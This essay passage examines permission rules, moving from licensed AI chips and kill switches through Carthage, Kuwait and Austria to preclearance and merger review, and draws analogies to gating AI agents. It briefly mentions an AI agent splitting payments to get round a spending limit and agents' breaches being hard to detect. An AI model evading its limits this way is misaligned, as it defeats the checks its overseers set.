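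As *Resourced Authority* puts it, whoever holds the signing key is the governing authority. A government with that key could refuse licenses to a political opponent's company or to a rival country's hospitals. A thief who copied it could issue himself unlimited licenses. If an attacker destroyed every copy, the chips would use up their allowance and never work again, so Petrie recommends keeping backups in several places.

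The usual remedy is to require several signatures. Suppose three governments each hold a key. If any one of them can license a chip, the most permissive government decides whether it runs, but if all three must sign, any one of them can shut the chip down by refusing. Requiring two of the three signatures prevents any single government from doing either, though two can still act together against the third. The two-person rule has the same weakness if both officers are dishonest.

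Petrie and colleagues also propose a baseline set of rules that a chip would revert to when its license expired. These rules could always permit small groups of chips to run, for example, or particular models that the authorities had already approved as safe. A hospital could then keep its scheduling assistant whatever the authority decided. But nobody could reliably correct the baseline later if it contained a mistake, such as an approved model that turned out to be dangerous. A milder option is to use the hardware only to prove what a chip has done. A state that fears foreign control would probably accept this more readily, but the hardware could not stop a chip from running without consent.

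The fear of kill switches is older than AI chips. When the United States considered sharing PAL technology with Pakistan, the Pakistanis worried that the devices might contain a kill switch that the Americans could use. Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber, made a similar argument publicly in August 2025, writing that the company's chips do not and should not have kill switches, because these would give hackers an opening and damage trust in American technology.

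Nvidia has a commercial interest in selling chips without restrictions, but its argument is partly right. A key that millions of chips depend on would be a very attractive target. The objection applies less to an expiring license than to a hidden off-switch, because a hacker who got into the network would find no "stop" command to send. The hacker could still try to block renewals, so the length of the license matters a great deal.

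### Laws and prototypes at the end of 2026

American lawmakers have so far focused on where chips are. The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, is meant to prevent smuggling to China. According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), the draft allowed for facility inspections, company statements, or signals from the chip that show its location. The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips* adds that chipmakers would have to tell the government if they suspected chips had reached a prohibited user.

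The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor of the bill, said in November that Nvidia's representatives had told him privately they could do the tracking. They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia didn't respond to requests for comment, so the claim depends on Foster's memory.

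Nvidia's later conduct supports him to some extent. On November 30, it announced that neoclouds (companies that rent out AI chips) outside the United States would have to report their chips' locations through its Fleet Intelligence software. The software already covered more than 100,000 processors, according to The Business Times' *Nvidia to expand national security, export control compliance*. Nvidia also promised physical inspections but did not say what would happen to customers who failed to comply, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*.

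The bill was close to passing in early December. The Senate's version of the annual defense bill included it in November, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). On December 3, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee gave the last approval needed to put it in the final package, Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reported. Congress still had to pass the package, as it has every year for half a century. The bill would direct the Commerce Department to require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips sent abroad. That would help the government find a diverted chip, but the chip could still compute without a license.

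The technology for such a chip is also at an early stage. In April 2026, Ansari assessed 20 hardware mechanisms and placed on-chip metering of computation in the category "requires R&D", for plausible ideas with no working prototype. Some components exist. The H100 can count its own operations, but its designers intended the counters for finding faults, and someone with firmware access can reach them. Researchers have also used existing secure processors to test a model without revealing the model to the tester or the test to the developer.

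Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop a full mechanism, and another four years to get it into enough of the world's chips. If they started at the beginning of 2027, the locks would be widespread between mid-2032 and 2035. A firmware version could arrive much sooner on chips whose makers and owners cooperate.

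## What happened to states that had to ask before acting?

Treaties have sometimes required a state to get another's consent before it went to war, leased land or gave up its independence. These states faced no physical barrier to acting without consent, such as the code that locks a nuclear weapon. They complied as long as breaking the rule looked worse than obeying it, or a stronger power was ready to defend the rule.

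Carthage obeyed Rome for about 50 years, then fought without permission, and Rome destroyed it. Kuwait kept its promises to Britain for 62 years, until the two ended the arrangement by agreement. The permission rule for Austria helped block a customs union with Germany in 1931 but didn't stop Germany from annexing the country in 1938. These cases show some of the ways such rules fail, but three cases are too few to show how often they do.

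### Carthage and the peace of 201 BC

Carthage, a trading city in what is now Tunisia, lost its second war against Rome at the battle of Zama. The Greek historian Polybius lists the peace terms (15.18, English translation at Project Gutenberg). Carthage kept its African towns and its own laws, and Rome put no garrison in the city. In return, Carthage had to pay 10,000 talents of silver over 50 years, hand over 100 young men as hostages and accept limits on its arms. The treaty also banned it from waging war outside Africa and required Rome's consent for any war within Africa.

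Other accounts differ on which wars the clause covered. The Roman historian Livy (30.37) says Carthage needed permission for any war, in Africa or elsewhere. Appian, a Greek historian of the second century AD, says Carthage could not fight Masinissa or any other friend of Rome (Perseids' *Punic Wars*). The nineteenth-century historian Theodor Mommsen read the clause as requiring permission only for wars beyond Carthage's own territory, but banning war against Rome's allies altogether.

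The wording mattered because Masinissa, king of neighboring Numidia, was both Rome's ally and the man most likely to attack Carthage. Livy (42.23) describes Carthaginian envoys telling the Senate in 172 BC that the ban on war against Rome's allies deterred them from driving the Numidians out, even though they knew they would be fighting on their own land.

Another clause made a quarrel almost certain. It required Carthage to return to Masinissa all the land and towns that had belonged to him or his ancestors within frontiers that Rome would assign. As long as those frontiers stayed vague, he could keep claiming more places as former family property.

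### A judge with a favorite

Masinissa soon seized Carthaginian land on that ground. Carthage appealed to Rome, which sent arbitrators with instructions to favor him as much as they could, according to Appian's *The Punic Wars*. On a later visit, the Roman envoys refused to hear either side. They walked between the parties with outstretched hands to command them to keep the peace, which left Masinissa with everything he had taken.

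Mommsen's *The History of Rome* dates the first attack on Emporiae, the richest part of Carthage's territory, to 193 BC. By 172 BC, the Carthaginians were complaining that they had lost 70 villages in two years. In Livy's account, they asked the Senate to judge the dispute fairly, to let them defend themselves, or at least to decide once and for all how much of their land Masinissa was to have. The second request sought the consent that the treaty required, and Rome did not grant it.

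Mommsen described Rome as "at once umpire and party in the cause". Rome gained from a strong Numidia and a weak Carthage, so each refusal served its interests. Polybius, who lived through the last decades of the dispute and knew leading Romans, thought that the Roman judges ruled against Carthage out of self-interest. Appian says the same but is less reliable, because he wrote some 300 years later and reports secret instructions that few people could have seen.

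Delaying an answer worked as well as refusing permission. Appian reports that when Masinissa claimed the "big fields" and a district of 50 towns, Rome promised to send arbitrators but held them back until Carthage's cause looked close to ruin. Under a fail-closed rule without a deadline, an authority can refuse by not answering, and it doesn't have to give a reason. Rome had no deadline, whereas the council that decides on protected trees in Thanet has eight weeks.

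The envoys, among them the senator Cato, finally asked both sides to submit the whole dispute to them. Masinissa agreed because he trusted the Romans, but the Carthaginians had learned from experience to expect an unfair ruling and declined. By then Rome's partiality had weakened the requirement to ask permission, because a state that expects to lose every time has little reason to keep asking.

### The march to Oroscopa

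Carthage was partly to blame. Its popular party had earlier encouraged an attack on Masinissa's subjects camping on disputed land. The party then banished about 40 of his supporters from the city, and when his son Gulussa came to ask for their return, one of the party's leaders ambushed him on the way home and killed some of his attendants. Masinissa used the ambush as an excuse to besiege Oroscopa, a town he had long wanted.

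Carthage sent 25,000 infantry and 400 cavalry under a general named Hasdrubal, and 6,000 Numidian horsemen deserted to him. Appian records no request to Rome before the army marched. Hasdrubal won some skirmishes, but Masinissa drew him into barren country, fought him for a day and then surrounded his camp.

According to Appian, Roman envoys arrived during the siege with orders to end the fighting if Masinissa was losing and to encourage him if he was winning, and they encouraged him. The Carthaginians ate their pack animals and horses and burned their shields for fuel. When they surrendered, Gulussa's cavalry killed many of them as they walked out unarmed. Appian says only a few of 58,000 men got home. That total is nearly twice the force he describes at the start, although he adds that recruits had joined along the way.

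The best date for the breach is 151 BC, although modern accounts give either 151 or 149, and the Perseids text of Appian puts 150 in the margin beside Hasdrubal's march. The historian William Harris concludes that the fighting, the surrender and the massacre were probably over by late 151. Appian's story also rules out 149. The young Scipio Aemilianus watches the battle while on an errand from the Roman army in Spain, where he was serving under Lucullus, a consul of 151. By 149, the year Rome declared war, Scipio was an officer in the force attacking Carthage.

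### The breach as a pretext

To undo the damage, the Carthaginians condemned Hasdrubal and other leaders to death and sent ambassadors to Rome to blame these men for the war. A senator asked why Carthage had waited until it lost to condemn anyone or send an embassy, and the ambassadors had no answer. When they asked how they could atone, the Senate told them to "make it right with the Roman people". A second embassy asked what that meant, and the Senate replied only that the Carthaginians already knew.

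Appian believed that the Senate had decided on war earlier and was looking for an excuse. The consuls sailed with secret orders to continue the war until they had razed the city. Carthage surrendered its weapons, but the consuls then demanded that its people abandon the city and move about 16 kilometers inland. They refused and held out until 146 BC, when the Romans destroyed Carthage and sold some 50,000 survivors into slavery.

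Historians still disagree about why Rome wanted the war, variously citing fear of a commercial rival, greed for loot and quarrels among Roman politicians. But the permission rule gave Rome a legal ground for war that it would otherwise have lacked. In a speech Appian wrote for them (available from Perseus), the Carthaginian envoys point out that they had paid the tribute and kept no forbidden ships or elephants. The wording is Appian's, but the argument is a good one. Carthage had kept to the treaty's limits on its strength and had broken the requirement to ask permission, after its neighbor had spent decades taking its land.

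An authority in Rome's position benefits from refusing permission because refusal keeps the other party weak, and if that party finally acts without consent, the authority can punish it.

### Kuwait and Britain, 1899 to 1961

Sheikh Mubarak of Kuwait wanted his agreement with Britain, unlike a ruler who has peace terms imposed after a defeat. He had taken power in 1896 by killing two of his brothers, and he feared the Ottoman Empire, which claimed his territory. Britain turned down his first requests for protection but changed its mind when it began to worry that Russia or Germany might build a railway to a port on the Persian Gulf.

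On January 23, 1899, Mubarak signed a short undertaking with Malcolm Meade, Britain's senior official in the Gulf. He promised for himself and his successors not to receive the representative of any foreign government without Britain's prior approval. He also promised not to cede, sell, lease or mortgage any of his land to another government or its subjects without Britain's consent. The undertaking gave him nothing in return. In a separate letter, Meade offered him 15,000 rupees and Britain's "good offices" for as long as he kept his word, and told him to keep the agreement secret unless Britain allowed him to reveal it.

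A secret rule can't deter outsiders, so it depends on the bound party to refuse them. Mubarak did so in 1900, when a German mission asked him for land for the terminus of the planned Baghdad railway. Britain kept its side of the agreement in 1901, when one of its warships stopped an Ottoman vessel from landing troops at Kuwait. From 1904, Britain also had an agent living in the town, who was well placed to notice a foreign consul or a surveyor.

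The range of actions that required permission grew. In 1913, Mubarak promised not to grant an oil concession to anyone whom Britain had not approved. British officials later insisted that any company drilling in Kuwait be British, which shut out the American firm Gulf Oil. They dropped this condition in 1932 under pressure from the American government, and in 1934 Kuwait's ruler gave the concession to a company that Gulf and a British firm owned equally. Britain had a commercial interest and had used its veto to favor British companies. It gave way because another strong state objected, which nobody had been able to do for Carthage.

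Britain also sacrificed Kuwait's interests when it wanted to please other allies. At the conference of Uqair in 1922, the British official Percy Cox drew a border that gave Ibn Saud, the future king of Saudi Arabia, about two-thirds of the territory Kuwait claimed. A British officer represented Kuwait's sheikh, who was not there. Kuwait's rulers resented the loss for years.

Kuwait's rulers nevertheless kept to the agreement, probably because they had more to lose by leaving it. When Ibn Saud's followers attacked Kuwait in 1920, Britain sent ships and aircraft. Rome had promised only that it would not attack Carthage, and it stood by while others did. Britain was partial too, but it defended Kuwait against the threats to its existence.

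The rule loosened as Kuwait grew rich from oil. Britain allowed the United States to open a consulate there in 1951, and Kuwait began to handle more of its own foreign affairs. On June 19, 1961, the two governments exchanged notes that canceled the 1899 agreement because it was inconsistent with Kuwait's independence. Britain added that it remained ready to help if Kuwait asked.

Kuwait asked Britain for help within two weeks, after Iraq's leader, Abd al-Karim Qasim, claimed the country on June 25. British troops began landing on July 1, and an Arab League force replaced them in the autumn. Britain defended Kuwait even though the permission rule had ended, which suggests that it no longer needed a veto over Kuwait's decisions to have a reason to protect the country.

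### Austria and the Council of the League

When the Austro-Hungarian Empire collapsed in 1918, the assembly of its German-speaking lands declared their new republic a part of Germany. The victors of the First World War did not want a larger Germany, so Article 88 of the Treaty of Saint-Germain (1919) made Austria's independence "inalienable otherwise than with the consent of the Council of the League of Nations". Austria also promised to avoid any act that might directly or indirectly compromise its independence. Germany accepted a matching duty in the Treaty of Versailles.

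The Council normally decided by unanimous vote, so France or Italy alone could refuse, and the authority was less broadly shared than it looked. Austrians who wanted union with Germany mainly had to persuade the member most afraid of Germany. In 1921, voters in the provinces of Tyrol and Salzburg supported union by margins of almost 99% in unofficial votes, but these did not lead to union.

In 1922, when Austria's currency was failing, several states guaranteed it a loan of 650 million gold crowns. In return, Austria signed a protocol at Geneva in which it repeated its promise and agreed not to threaten its economic independence by giving any state special or exclusive advantages. The rule now covered trade deals as well as political union, though nobody had listed which deals. A League commissioner supervised Austria's finances until 1926.

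### Eight votes to seven

In March 1931, Germany and Austria announced a plan for a customs union that would abolish duties on trade between them and set a common tariff toward other countries. Each would keep its own customs service and parliament, and either could leave after giving notice. Austria did not ask for the consent of the League of Nations Council, because it held that the plan left its independence intact. France, Italy and Czechoslovakia disagreed, and the Council asked the Permanent Court of International Justice for an advisory opinion.

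The Court had to decide whether the plan required permission. On September 5, 1931, it held by eight votes to seven that the customs union would be incompatible with the 1922 protocol. The majority took independence to mean that Austria remained a separate state with sole power over its own decisions, including economic ones. It accepted that a customs union would not in itself end that independence. But the protocol also covered arrangements that threatened it, and this one would give Germany advantages that other states would not share. Six of the eight judges in the majority declared that the plan would also breach Article 88.

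One judge in the majority, Dionisio Anzilotti, reasoned differently. Given the long political campaign for union and the difference in strength between the two economies, he thought it reasonably likely that Austria would come to depend on Germany and that economic union would prepare the way for political union.

The seven dissenters thought that making such forecasts was not a court's job. They argued that many treaties restrict what a state can do, and that a state stays independent as long as it keeps the power to decide for itself. The plan bound both countries equally and left each free to withdraw. They complained that the majority had not explained how the union would endanger Austria.

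The dissenters were right that the text of the plan transferred no political power, but Anzilotti had the better argument about risk, since a rule against endangering independence is useless if it applies only after independence is lost. The same difficulty arises with an AI agent when each of its steps is harmless by itself. A rule about effects catches more than a rule about listed actions, but reasonable judges can disagree about which effects it covers.

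Austria and Germany abandoned the plan on September 3, two days before the Court published its opinion. Austria's largest bank, the Creditanstalt, had failed in May, and France had made its help conditional on Austria giving up the plan. Austria complied because it needed the money, much as it had in 1922.

### The annexation of 1938

The rule's protection against Germany depended on states willing to fight. In July 1934, Austrian Nazis murdered Chancellor Engelbert Dollfuss during an attempted coup, and Italy's dictator, Benito Mussolini, moved troops to the Austrian border as a warning to Hitler. By 1938, Mussolini had become Hitler's partner.

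In March 1938, Chancellor Kurt Schuschnigg called a vote on keeping Austria independent. Hitler threatened to invade, and Schuschnigg resigned on March 11. German troops crossed the border the next morning, and a law of March 13 made Austria part of Germany. Nobody asked the League Council for consent, and Germany had already left the League.

Britain protested, but it had already told Schuschnigg that it could not guarantee protection. France was between governments. Prime Minister Neville Chamberlain told Parliament that only force could have prevented the annexation. Mexico protested to the League of Nations. Within weeks, Britain had reduced its diplomatic mission in Vienna to a consulate-general.

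Article 88 was an odd rule to test in this way because it restricted Austria, whose government was trying to keep the country independent by 1938. Germany was the state that broke the settlement. After the Second World War, the victors wrote a simpler rule into the Austrian State Treaty of 1955, which prohibits political or economic union with Germany and has no provision for anyone to consent to it.

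### The cases compared

| | Carthage | Kuwait | Austria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gated actions | War in Africa (war elsewhere was banned, in Polybius' version) | Receiving foreign representatives; giving up land; later, oil concessions | Giving up independence; from 1922, trade deals that threatened it |
| Consenting authority | Rome | Britain | The League's Council, by unanimous vote |
| What the state received | Peace, its own laws and no garrison | Money, diplomatic support and, in practice, military protection | Loans, and a promise by Germany to respect its independence |
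| How others would notice a breach | An army on the march; Roman envoys | A resident British agent | Public announcements; a League commissioner until 1926 |
| How the rule ended | Carthage broke it, and Rome destroyed the city | Both sides canceled it in 1961 | Germany annexed Austria without consent |

In each case the act was easy to detect, because armies and railway concessions are hard to hide and Austria announced its customs union itself. The problems arose from how the authority decided and what it did afterwards.

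A simple inequality helps to separate the causes. A state has reason to obey a permission rule as long as

c < b + pF,

where c is what it loses by obeying, b is the value of the benefits it would forfeit by a breach, F is the cost of being punished, and p is the extra chance of punishment that a breach brings. Suppose that obeying means losing a province worth 100, that protection is worth 20, and that punishment would cost 400. If a breach adds 30 percentage points to the chance of punishment, the right-hand side is 140 and the state obeys. If it adds only 10 points, the right-hand side falls to 60 and the state fights.

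Carthage lost more by obeying each time its land was seized, and Rome gave it little that it could forfeit by disobeying. If Appian is right that the Senate already wanted war, disobeying also added less danger than it seemed to, because Rome might well have attacked anyway. Kuwait lost some land and bargaining power by obeying, but the protection it would have forfeited by disobeying was worth more. Hitler faced almost no chance of punishment in 1938 because no power would fight. None of these governments weighed their choices this neatly, and Carthage clearly misjudged what would follow.

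The ban on war became unbearable for Carthage because Rome favored its attacker, Masinissa, and the ban stopped Carthage from fighting back. Partiality alone doesn't make a rule unbearable, since Britain was partial at Uqair and Kuwait still kept its word. Either a fair judge or a right to repel raids without asking would have made the ban tolerable. Constitutions often contain such emergency exceptions, though these bring their own problems. A fixed border and a deadline for Rome's answer would also have helped, because Masinissa profited from the lack of both.

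Austria's case instead suggests that a permission rule lasts only while somebody is willing to enforce it. Article 88 was the same in 1931 and 1938. In 1931, France was prepared to withhold money that Austria needed. In 1938, enforcement would have meant war, and the members of the Council were not prepared to fight one.

### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

Some Carthaginians lost their homes while Rome considered its answer. An AI agent loses nothing comparable, as far as anyone knows, when a gate refuses its request, so the argument for letting a threatened state defend itself does not apply to the agent. A slow or biased refusal harms the user instead. If the dental practice's manager never answers the request to buy a compressor, her own patients have to wait.

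The means of control also differ. Rome could not inspect Carthage's motives, retrain its assembly or put a gate between Hasdrubal and the road to Oroscopa. A company can do something like all three to an AI agent. But threats do little to deter an agent that owns nothing, so an inequality about punishment describes it poorly. Agents' breaches are also much harder to see than a marching army, as the late discoveries at AISI and Anthropic showed.

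The comparison is closer for companies and states that run AI systems. Suppose several countries agree not to train models above a certain size unless all of them consent. If one country secretly breaks the rule and also vetoes a rival's request, the rival is in roughly Carthage's position. It can obey and fall further behind, or break the agreement and give the cheat an excuse to retaliate.

Carthage could march without permission, however badly that ended, but a state whose AI chips lock without a signed license could not train its model at all. Such a lock would restrain a reckless state more effectively, but it would also be harsher on a state that an unfair authority had refused. A government that knows this history would have good reason to ask, before accepting the lock, who would hear its appeal and how long an answer could take.

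## How have courts and regulators enforced prior consent?

Rome sent an army when Carthage broke its permission rule. In a country with working courts, a judge can instead rule that an act without consent has no legal force. For example, if a county redraws its voting districts without permission, a judge can bar it from using the new map, though this works only if county officials obey the ruling.

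Three rules requiring prior consent or review have a long record. The US Constitution requires states to get Congress's consent before going to war or making certain agreements. From 1965 to 2013, the Voting Rights Act required some states and counties to get federal approval before changing their voting rules. Merger law stops large companies from combining until a competition authority has had time to examine the deal. Courts undid breaches of these rules, but only when somebody noticed the breach and a court could undo the act.

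### War, troops and emergencies

The Compact Clause of the US Constitution forbids a state to keep troops or warships in peacetime, make an agreement or compact with another state or a foreign power, or engage in war without the consent of Congress. A state may go to war without that consent if it is "actually invaded, or in such imminent danger as will not admit of delay". Carthage, which needed Rome's consent to go to war, had no such exception when Masinissa took its villages.

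The second half of the exception depends on how fast Congress can answer. In 1789, a governor might have waited weeks for a reply, so many threats would have qualified. Congress can now meet within days, so fewer threats should qualify.

The exception would not work as a limit if governors had the final say on what counts as an invasion. In January 2024, Governor Greg Abbott of Texas declared that illegal immigration was an invasion and that his state had a right to defend itself. A federal judge ruled the next month that a surge in immigration was not an invasion in the Constitution's sense. Texas appealed, and at least one appeals judge has argued that courts shouldn't review such claims, which would leave the decision to the governor.

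### A boundary that Congress never voted on

In *Virginia v. Tennessee* (1893), the Supreme Court declined to read the ban on agreements between states literally, which would have stopped two states from sharing a bridge until Congress approved. Commissioners from Virginia and Tennessee had marked a boundary in 1802, and both legislatures ratified it the next year. More than 85 years later, Virginia claimed a strip about 113 miles long and two to eight miles wide on Tennessee's side, arguing that the agreement was void because Congress had never consented.

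Justice Stephen Field's opinion narrowed the consent requirement based on the clause's purpose. He concluded that it covers only agreements that tend to increase the states' political power at the expense of the federal government. In his view, Massachusetts should not need Congress's consent to send exhibits to the Chicago World's Fair by way of New York's Erie Canal, and states facing cholera should not have to wait for a Congress that may not be in session. A boundary agreement might need consent if it moved a valuable piece of territory, but not if it only marked an existing line.

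Field also found that Congress had consented to this boundary. Justice Joseph Story had pointed out in *Green v. Biddle* (1823) that the Constitution doesn't prescribe a form for consent. Congress had used the line for decades when it drew court districts, tax districts and areas for federal elections. Field thought one such use might not have been enough, so he inferred consent from long silence combined with conduct that made sense only if Congress accepted the line.

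He expected consent to come first when a state wanted to keep troops or go to war. That distinction is sensible because Congress can reconsider a boundary after it is drawn, but it can't undo a battle. However, his test leaves each state to decide initially whether it needs consent. In 1978, the Court used the same test to uphold a multistate tax commission that Congress had never approved.

### Moving a polling station

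Before 1965, the federal government had to sue over each discriminatory voting rule separately. A Department of Justice official testified that these suits were complex and expensive, and that the rules stayed in use during the long litigation. Section 5 of the Voting Rights Act instead blocked every change to voting rules until the federal government or a court had cleared it, a procedure called preclearance.

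The rule applied only to places with a suspect record. According to the Department of Justice's *About Section 5 Of The Voting Rights Act*, the original formula covered states and counties that had used a test or device, such as a literacy test, to restrict voting and where fewer than half the adults had registered or voted in 1964. It covered seven whole states, six of them in the South, and parts of four others. Congress meant the rule to last five years but extended it four times, most recently in 2006 for 25 years.

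A covered county needed clearance even to move a polling station from a school under renovation to another school down the street. It had to prove that the move had neither the purpose nor the effect of denying anyone the vote because of race, color or membership in a language minority. The county usually sent its evidence to the Department of Justice, which had 60 days to object. The county could not lawfully make the move if the department objected, but it could go ahead if the department didn't reply in time.

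The department could get more time by asking questions, because a complete answer started a new 60-day period. If it asked on day 50 and the county answered on day 70, the deadline moved to day 130. The county could also go to a federal court in Washington, either at the start or after an objection, where three judges would consider the evidence afresh. More than 99% of changes went through the department, whose review was cheaper and had a deadline. No one could challenge a decision not to object, although opponents could still sue over the change under other laws.

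A jurisdiction could earn release, known as "bailout". Under the version in force from 1984, it had to show the Washington court a clean record for ten years, including that it had submitted every change and received no objections. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg, in her dissent in *Shelby County v. Holder* (2013), counted nearly 200 jurisdictions that had succeeded. This gave a county seeking release a reason to submit even changes that nobody was likely to notice.

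### Half a million requests

Covered jurisdictions submitted 556,268 changes between 1965 and 2013, according to the Department of Justice's *Section 5 Changes By Type And Year*. About 43% concerned polling places or towns annexing land. Redistricting plans, which can decide who wins, made up only 2%. In later years the department reviewed 14,000 to 20,000 changes a year, or roughly 55 to 75 per working day.

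The Justice Department objected to about 1% of all proposed voting changes. The rate fell from 14.2% in the first decade to 0.16% in the decade before the 2006 renewal, according to Chief Justice John Roberts's majority opinion in *Shelby County*. The decline may mean that discrimination had faded or that officials had stopped proposing changes they expected the department to reject. The department's testimony to the Senate supports the second explanation. Critics thought the rule had come to burden ordinary administration. The Heritage Foundation's *The Bailout Bait and Switch* argues that it presumed officials guilty and made them seek approval for routine acts such as moving a polling station.

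The objection rate can't settle this dispute, and it doesn't measure all of the rule's effects. Ginsburg cited evidence that jurisdictions had changed or withdrawn more than 800 proposals since 1982 after the department asked for more information.

Better evidence comes from comparing places that Congress brought under preclearance in 1975 with places it did not. *Do 40-Year-Old Facts Still Matter?* (Ang, 2019) found that coverage raised turnout by 4 to 8 percentage points in the long run, mainly because more minority citizens voted. Many newly covered places also had to provide election materials in other languages, so preclearance may not account for the whole increase.

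### Changes that nobody submitted

Section 5 had no technical gate, so a county could print new ballots without asking for approval. In South Dakota, the rule covered two counties with large Native American populations from 1976. The American Civil Liberties Union, which helped voters there sue in 2002, found that the state had since adopted more than 600 laws and regulations affecting voting in those counties and had submitted fewer than ten for approval.

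When somebody sued, the local federal court asked only whether a voting change had occurred, whether it had clearance and, if not, what to do about it. The court did not have to decide whether the change was discriminatory. Judges could forbid further use of the new rule, order a special election or void an election already held.

In Calera, a city in Shelby County, Alabama, the rule failed to prevent a violation but gave the department a way to reverse it. In 2008, the city asked the department to clear a map that eliminated its only majority-Black district. The department objected and also learned of 177 annexations that Calera had never submitted. The city held its election under the new map anyway, and the district's Black councilman lost. The department sued, the city restored the district, and he won the seat back.

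### After Shelby County v. Holder

Shelby County then challenged the law itself. In June 2013, the Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that Congress could no longer use the coverage formula, because it relied on decades-old facts to single out some states. The Court did not strike down preclearance. But without a valid formula, it applies only to jurisdictions where a court orders it, as the Department of Justice's *The Shelby County Decision* explains.

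Within hours of the Supreme Court's 2013 ruling in Shelby County v. Holder, Texas announced that it would enforce a photo-identification law that a federal court in Washington had refused to clear in 2012. Opponents sued under another part of the Voting Rights Act. A federal appeals court agreed in 2016 that the law had a discriminatory effect, but Texas had already used it in the 2014 elections. Preclearance would have kept the law from taking effect while the courts reviewed it, so the delay would have burdened the state rather than the voters.

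Studies of the wider effect disagree. *Voting Rights and the Resilience of Black Turnout* (Kyle Raze, 2022) found no significant fall in Black turnout relative to white turnout. Kevin Morris and Coryn Grange of the Brennan Center, which campaigns for voting rights, reported in 2024 that the gap between white and Black turnout had grown faster in formerly covered places than elsewhere. *Voter Purges After Shelby* (Catalina Feder and Michael Miller, 2020) found that formerly covered places increased the share of names they removed from their voter rolls by about 1.5 to 4.5 percentage points.

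These results can all be true. Officials may have purged more names while anger about the ruling brought other voters to the polls. Turnout also doesn't measure whether a new map makes some votes count for less. The Heritage Foundation's *An Assessment of Minority Voting Rights Obstacles in the United States* argues that Section 5 need not return, noting that the department has filed far fewer enforcement actions since the ruling. That is weak evidence, because the number depends partly on how often the department chooses to sue.

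### Waiting to merge

In the United States, the Hart-Scott-Rodino Act requires companies to report large mergers and wait before completing them. The Federal Trade Commission and the Department of Justice usually have 30 days to investigate, and they can extend the wait by demanding more information. If they still object when the wait ends, they have to persuade a court to stop the deal.

Gun-jumping means acting on a merger before the required waiting period ends. In 2021, the oil producers XCL and Verdun halted drilling at a company they were buying for $1.4 billion and coordinated its prices with their own while the purchase was still under review. The FTC said they were in violation for 94 days, and all three companies agreed to pay a total of $5.6 million.

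That penalty was a record for gun-jumping, but only 0.4% of the purchase price. The law allows penalties of up to $53,088 a day, according to the National Law Review's *FTC Settlement Signals Continued Scrutiny of HSR Avoidance* (2026). At that rate, a company that ignored the rule for a year would owe about $19 million. A buyer that expects to gain more than that from an early start has little reason to wait, unless it fears that a court will undo the deal.

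Some companies avoid asking for permission. The FTC accused the medical-device maker Edwards of buying a rival's subsidiary for $115 million, just under the $119.5 million reporting threshold, and paying another $25 million as a separate investment. Edwards and the seller agreed in July 2026 to pay $12 million. An AI agent that splits its payments gets around a spending limit in the same way. The merger rules disregard any arrangement whose purpose is to avoid a filing.

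An applicant can also mislead the authority. In August 2026, the investment firm KKR agreed to pay $250 million to settle government claims about at least 16 deals. The government alleged that KKR had left documents out of its filings, altered others and twice failed to file, according to Mondaq's *Another HSR Penalty Record*. KKR disputes the allegations, and the settlement still needed a court's approval when the government announced it.

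The European rules are stricter on paper. The Merger Regulation gives the European Commission 25 working days for a first review and normally another 90 for an in-depth one (Official Journal of the European Union, 2004). The clock can stop if a company fails to supply information. If the Commission misses its deadline, the merger counts as approved. A deal completed too early has no assured legal validity until it is cleared. The Commission can fine the companies up to 10% of their annual turnover, and it can order them to separate if it finds the merger harmful. It can also let a company proceed early when waiting would do serious damage.

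### Illumina and Grail

In September 2020, Illumina, an American maker of gene-sequencing machines, announced plans to buy Grail, which develops blood tests for cancer. Grail had no revenue anywhere, so the deal fell below the thresholds for review by the EU and its member states. The European Commission invited national authorities to refer the deal to it anyway, and six did.

Illumina completed the purchase in August 2021, while the Commission was still investigating, and maintained that the Commission had no jurisdiction. The Commission ordered interim measures to limit the harm to competition, prohibited the merger in September 2022 and fined Illumina €432 million, the full 10% of its turnover, in July 2023. The previous record fine, against the telecoms company Altice in 2018, was about 1% of turnover, according to Law360's *EU Illumina Grail Fine Cools Cos.' Merger Control Approach*.

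The Commission found that Illumina had weighed the risk of a fine against the fee it would owe if the deal collapsed, and had considered what it could earn by closing early even if it later had to sell Grail, according to Willkie's *EU fines DNA sequencing pioneer €432 million* (2023). A company can treat a fine with a known maximum as a price it may choose to pay, as under a liability rule. An order to separate the companies removes more of the gain, but not the profits made in the meantime.

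On September 3, 2024, the EU's highest court ruled that national authorities can't refer a merger to the European Commission if they have no power to review it themselves. According to the press release on the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Illumina-Grail merger* (2024) judgment, companies must be able to tell easily whether they need permission, and from whom. The Commission then withdrew the prohibition, the fine and the order to separate the companies. Illumina had already spun off Grail in June 2024, after American regulators also opposed the merger.

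Illumina was right about the law, but it took a risk. A lower EU court ruled against it in 2022, and the final ruling in its favor came three years after it closed the deal. A more cautious company would have waited for permission it did not need. A permission system should therefore have a quick way to decide whether the rule applies, separate from the decision on the request.

Field interpreted the Compact Clause by its purpose, whereas the European court insisted on fixed thresholds. With fixed thresholds, a company can tell whether a rule applies to it, but a deal like Edwards' can fall below them and go uncovered unless the rule also takes the deal's substance into account.

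### The design choices compared

| | Compact Clause | Voting Rights Act, Section 5 | US mergers | EU mergers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who carries the burden | The state, which must win over Congress | The jurisdiction, which must prove the change isn't discriminatory | The agencies, which must persuade a court to block the deal | The Commission, which must find harm to competition |
| What silence means | No deadline; long acceptance can count as consent | Permission after 60 days | Permission when the waiting period ends | Permission when the deadline passes |
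| What happens to an act without consent | A court can hold an agreement void | It is unenforceable, and a court can void an election | The companies pay daily penalties; a court may undo a harmful deal | Its validity depends on clearance; the companies face fines and may have to separate |
| How the duty ends | It is permanent | Ten years of good conduct | With each deal | With each deal |

### What would work for AI

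Putting the burden on the applicant makes sense when a company wants a regulator's permission to deploy an agent, because the company knows far more about the system than the regulator does. The KKR allegations suggest that the regulator should be able to inspect the underlying records and cancel permission obtained with false information, as the European Commission can.

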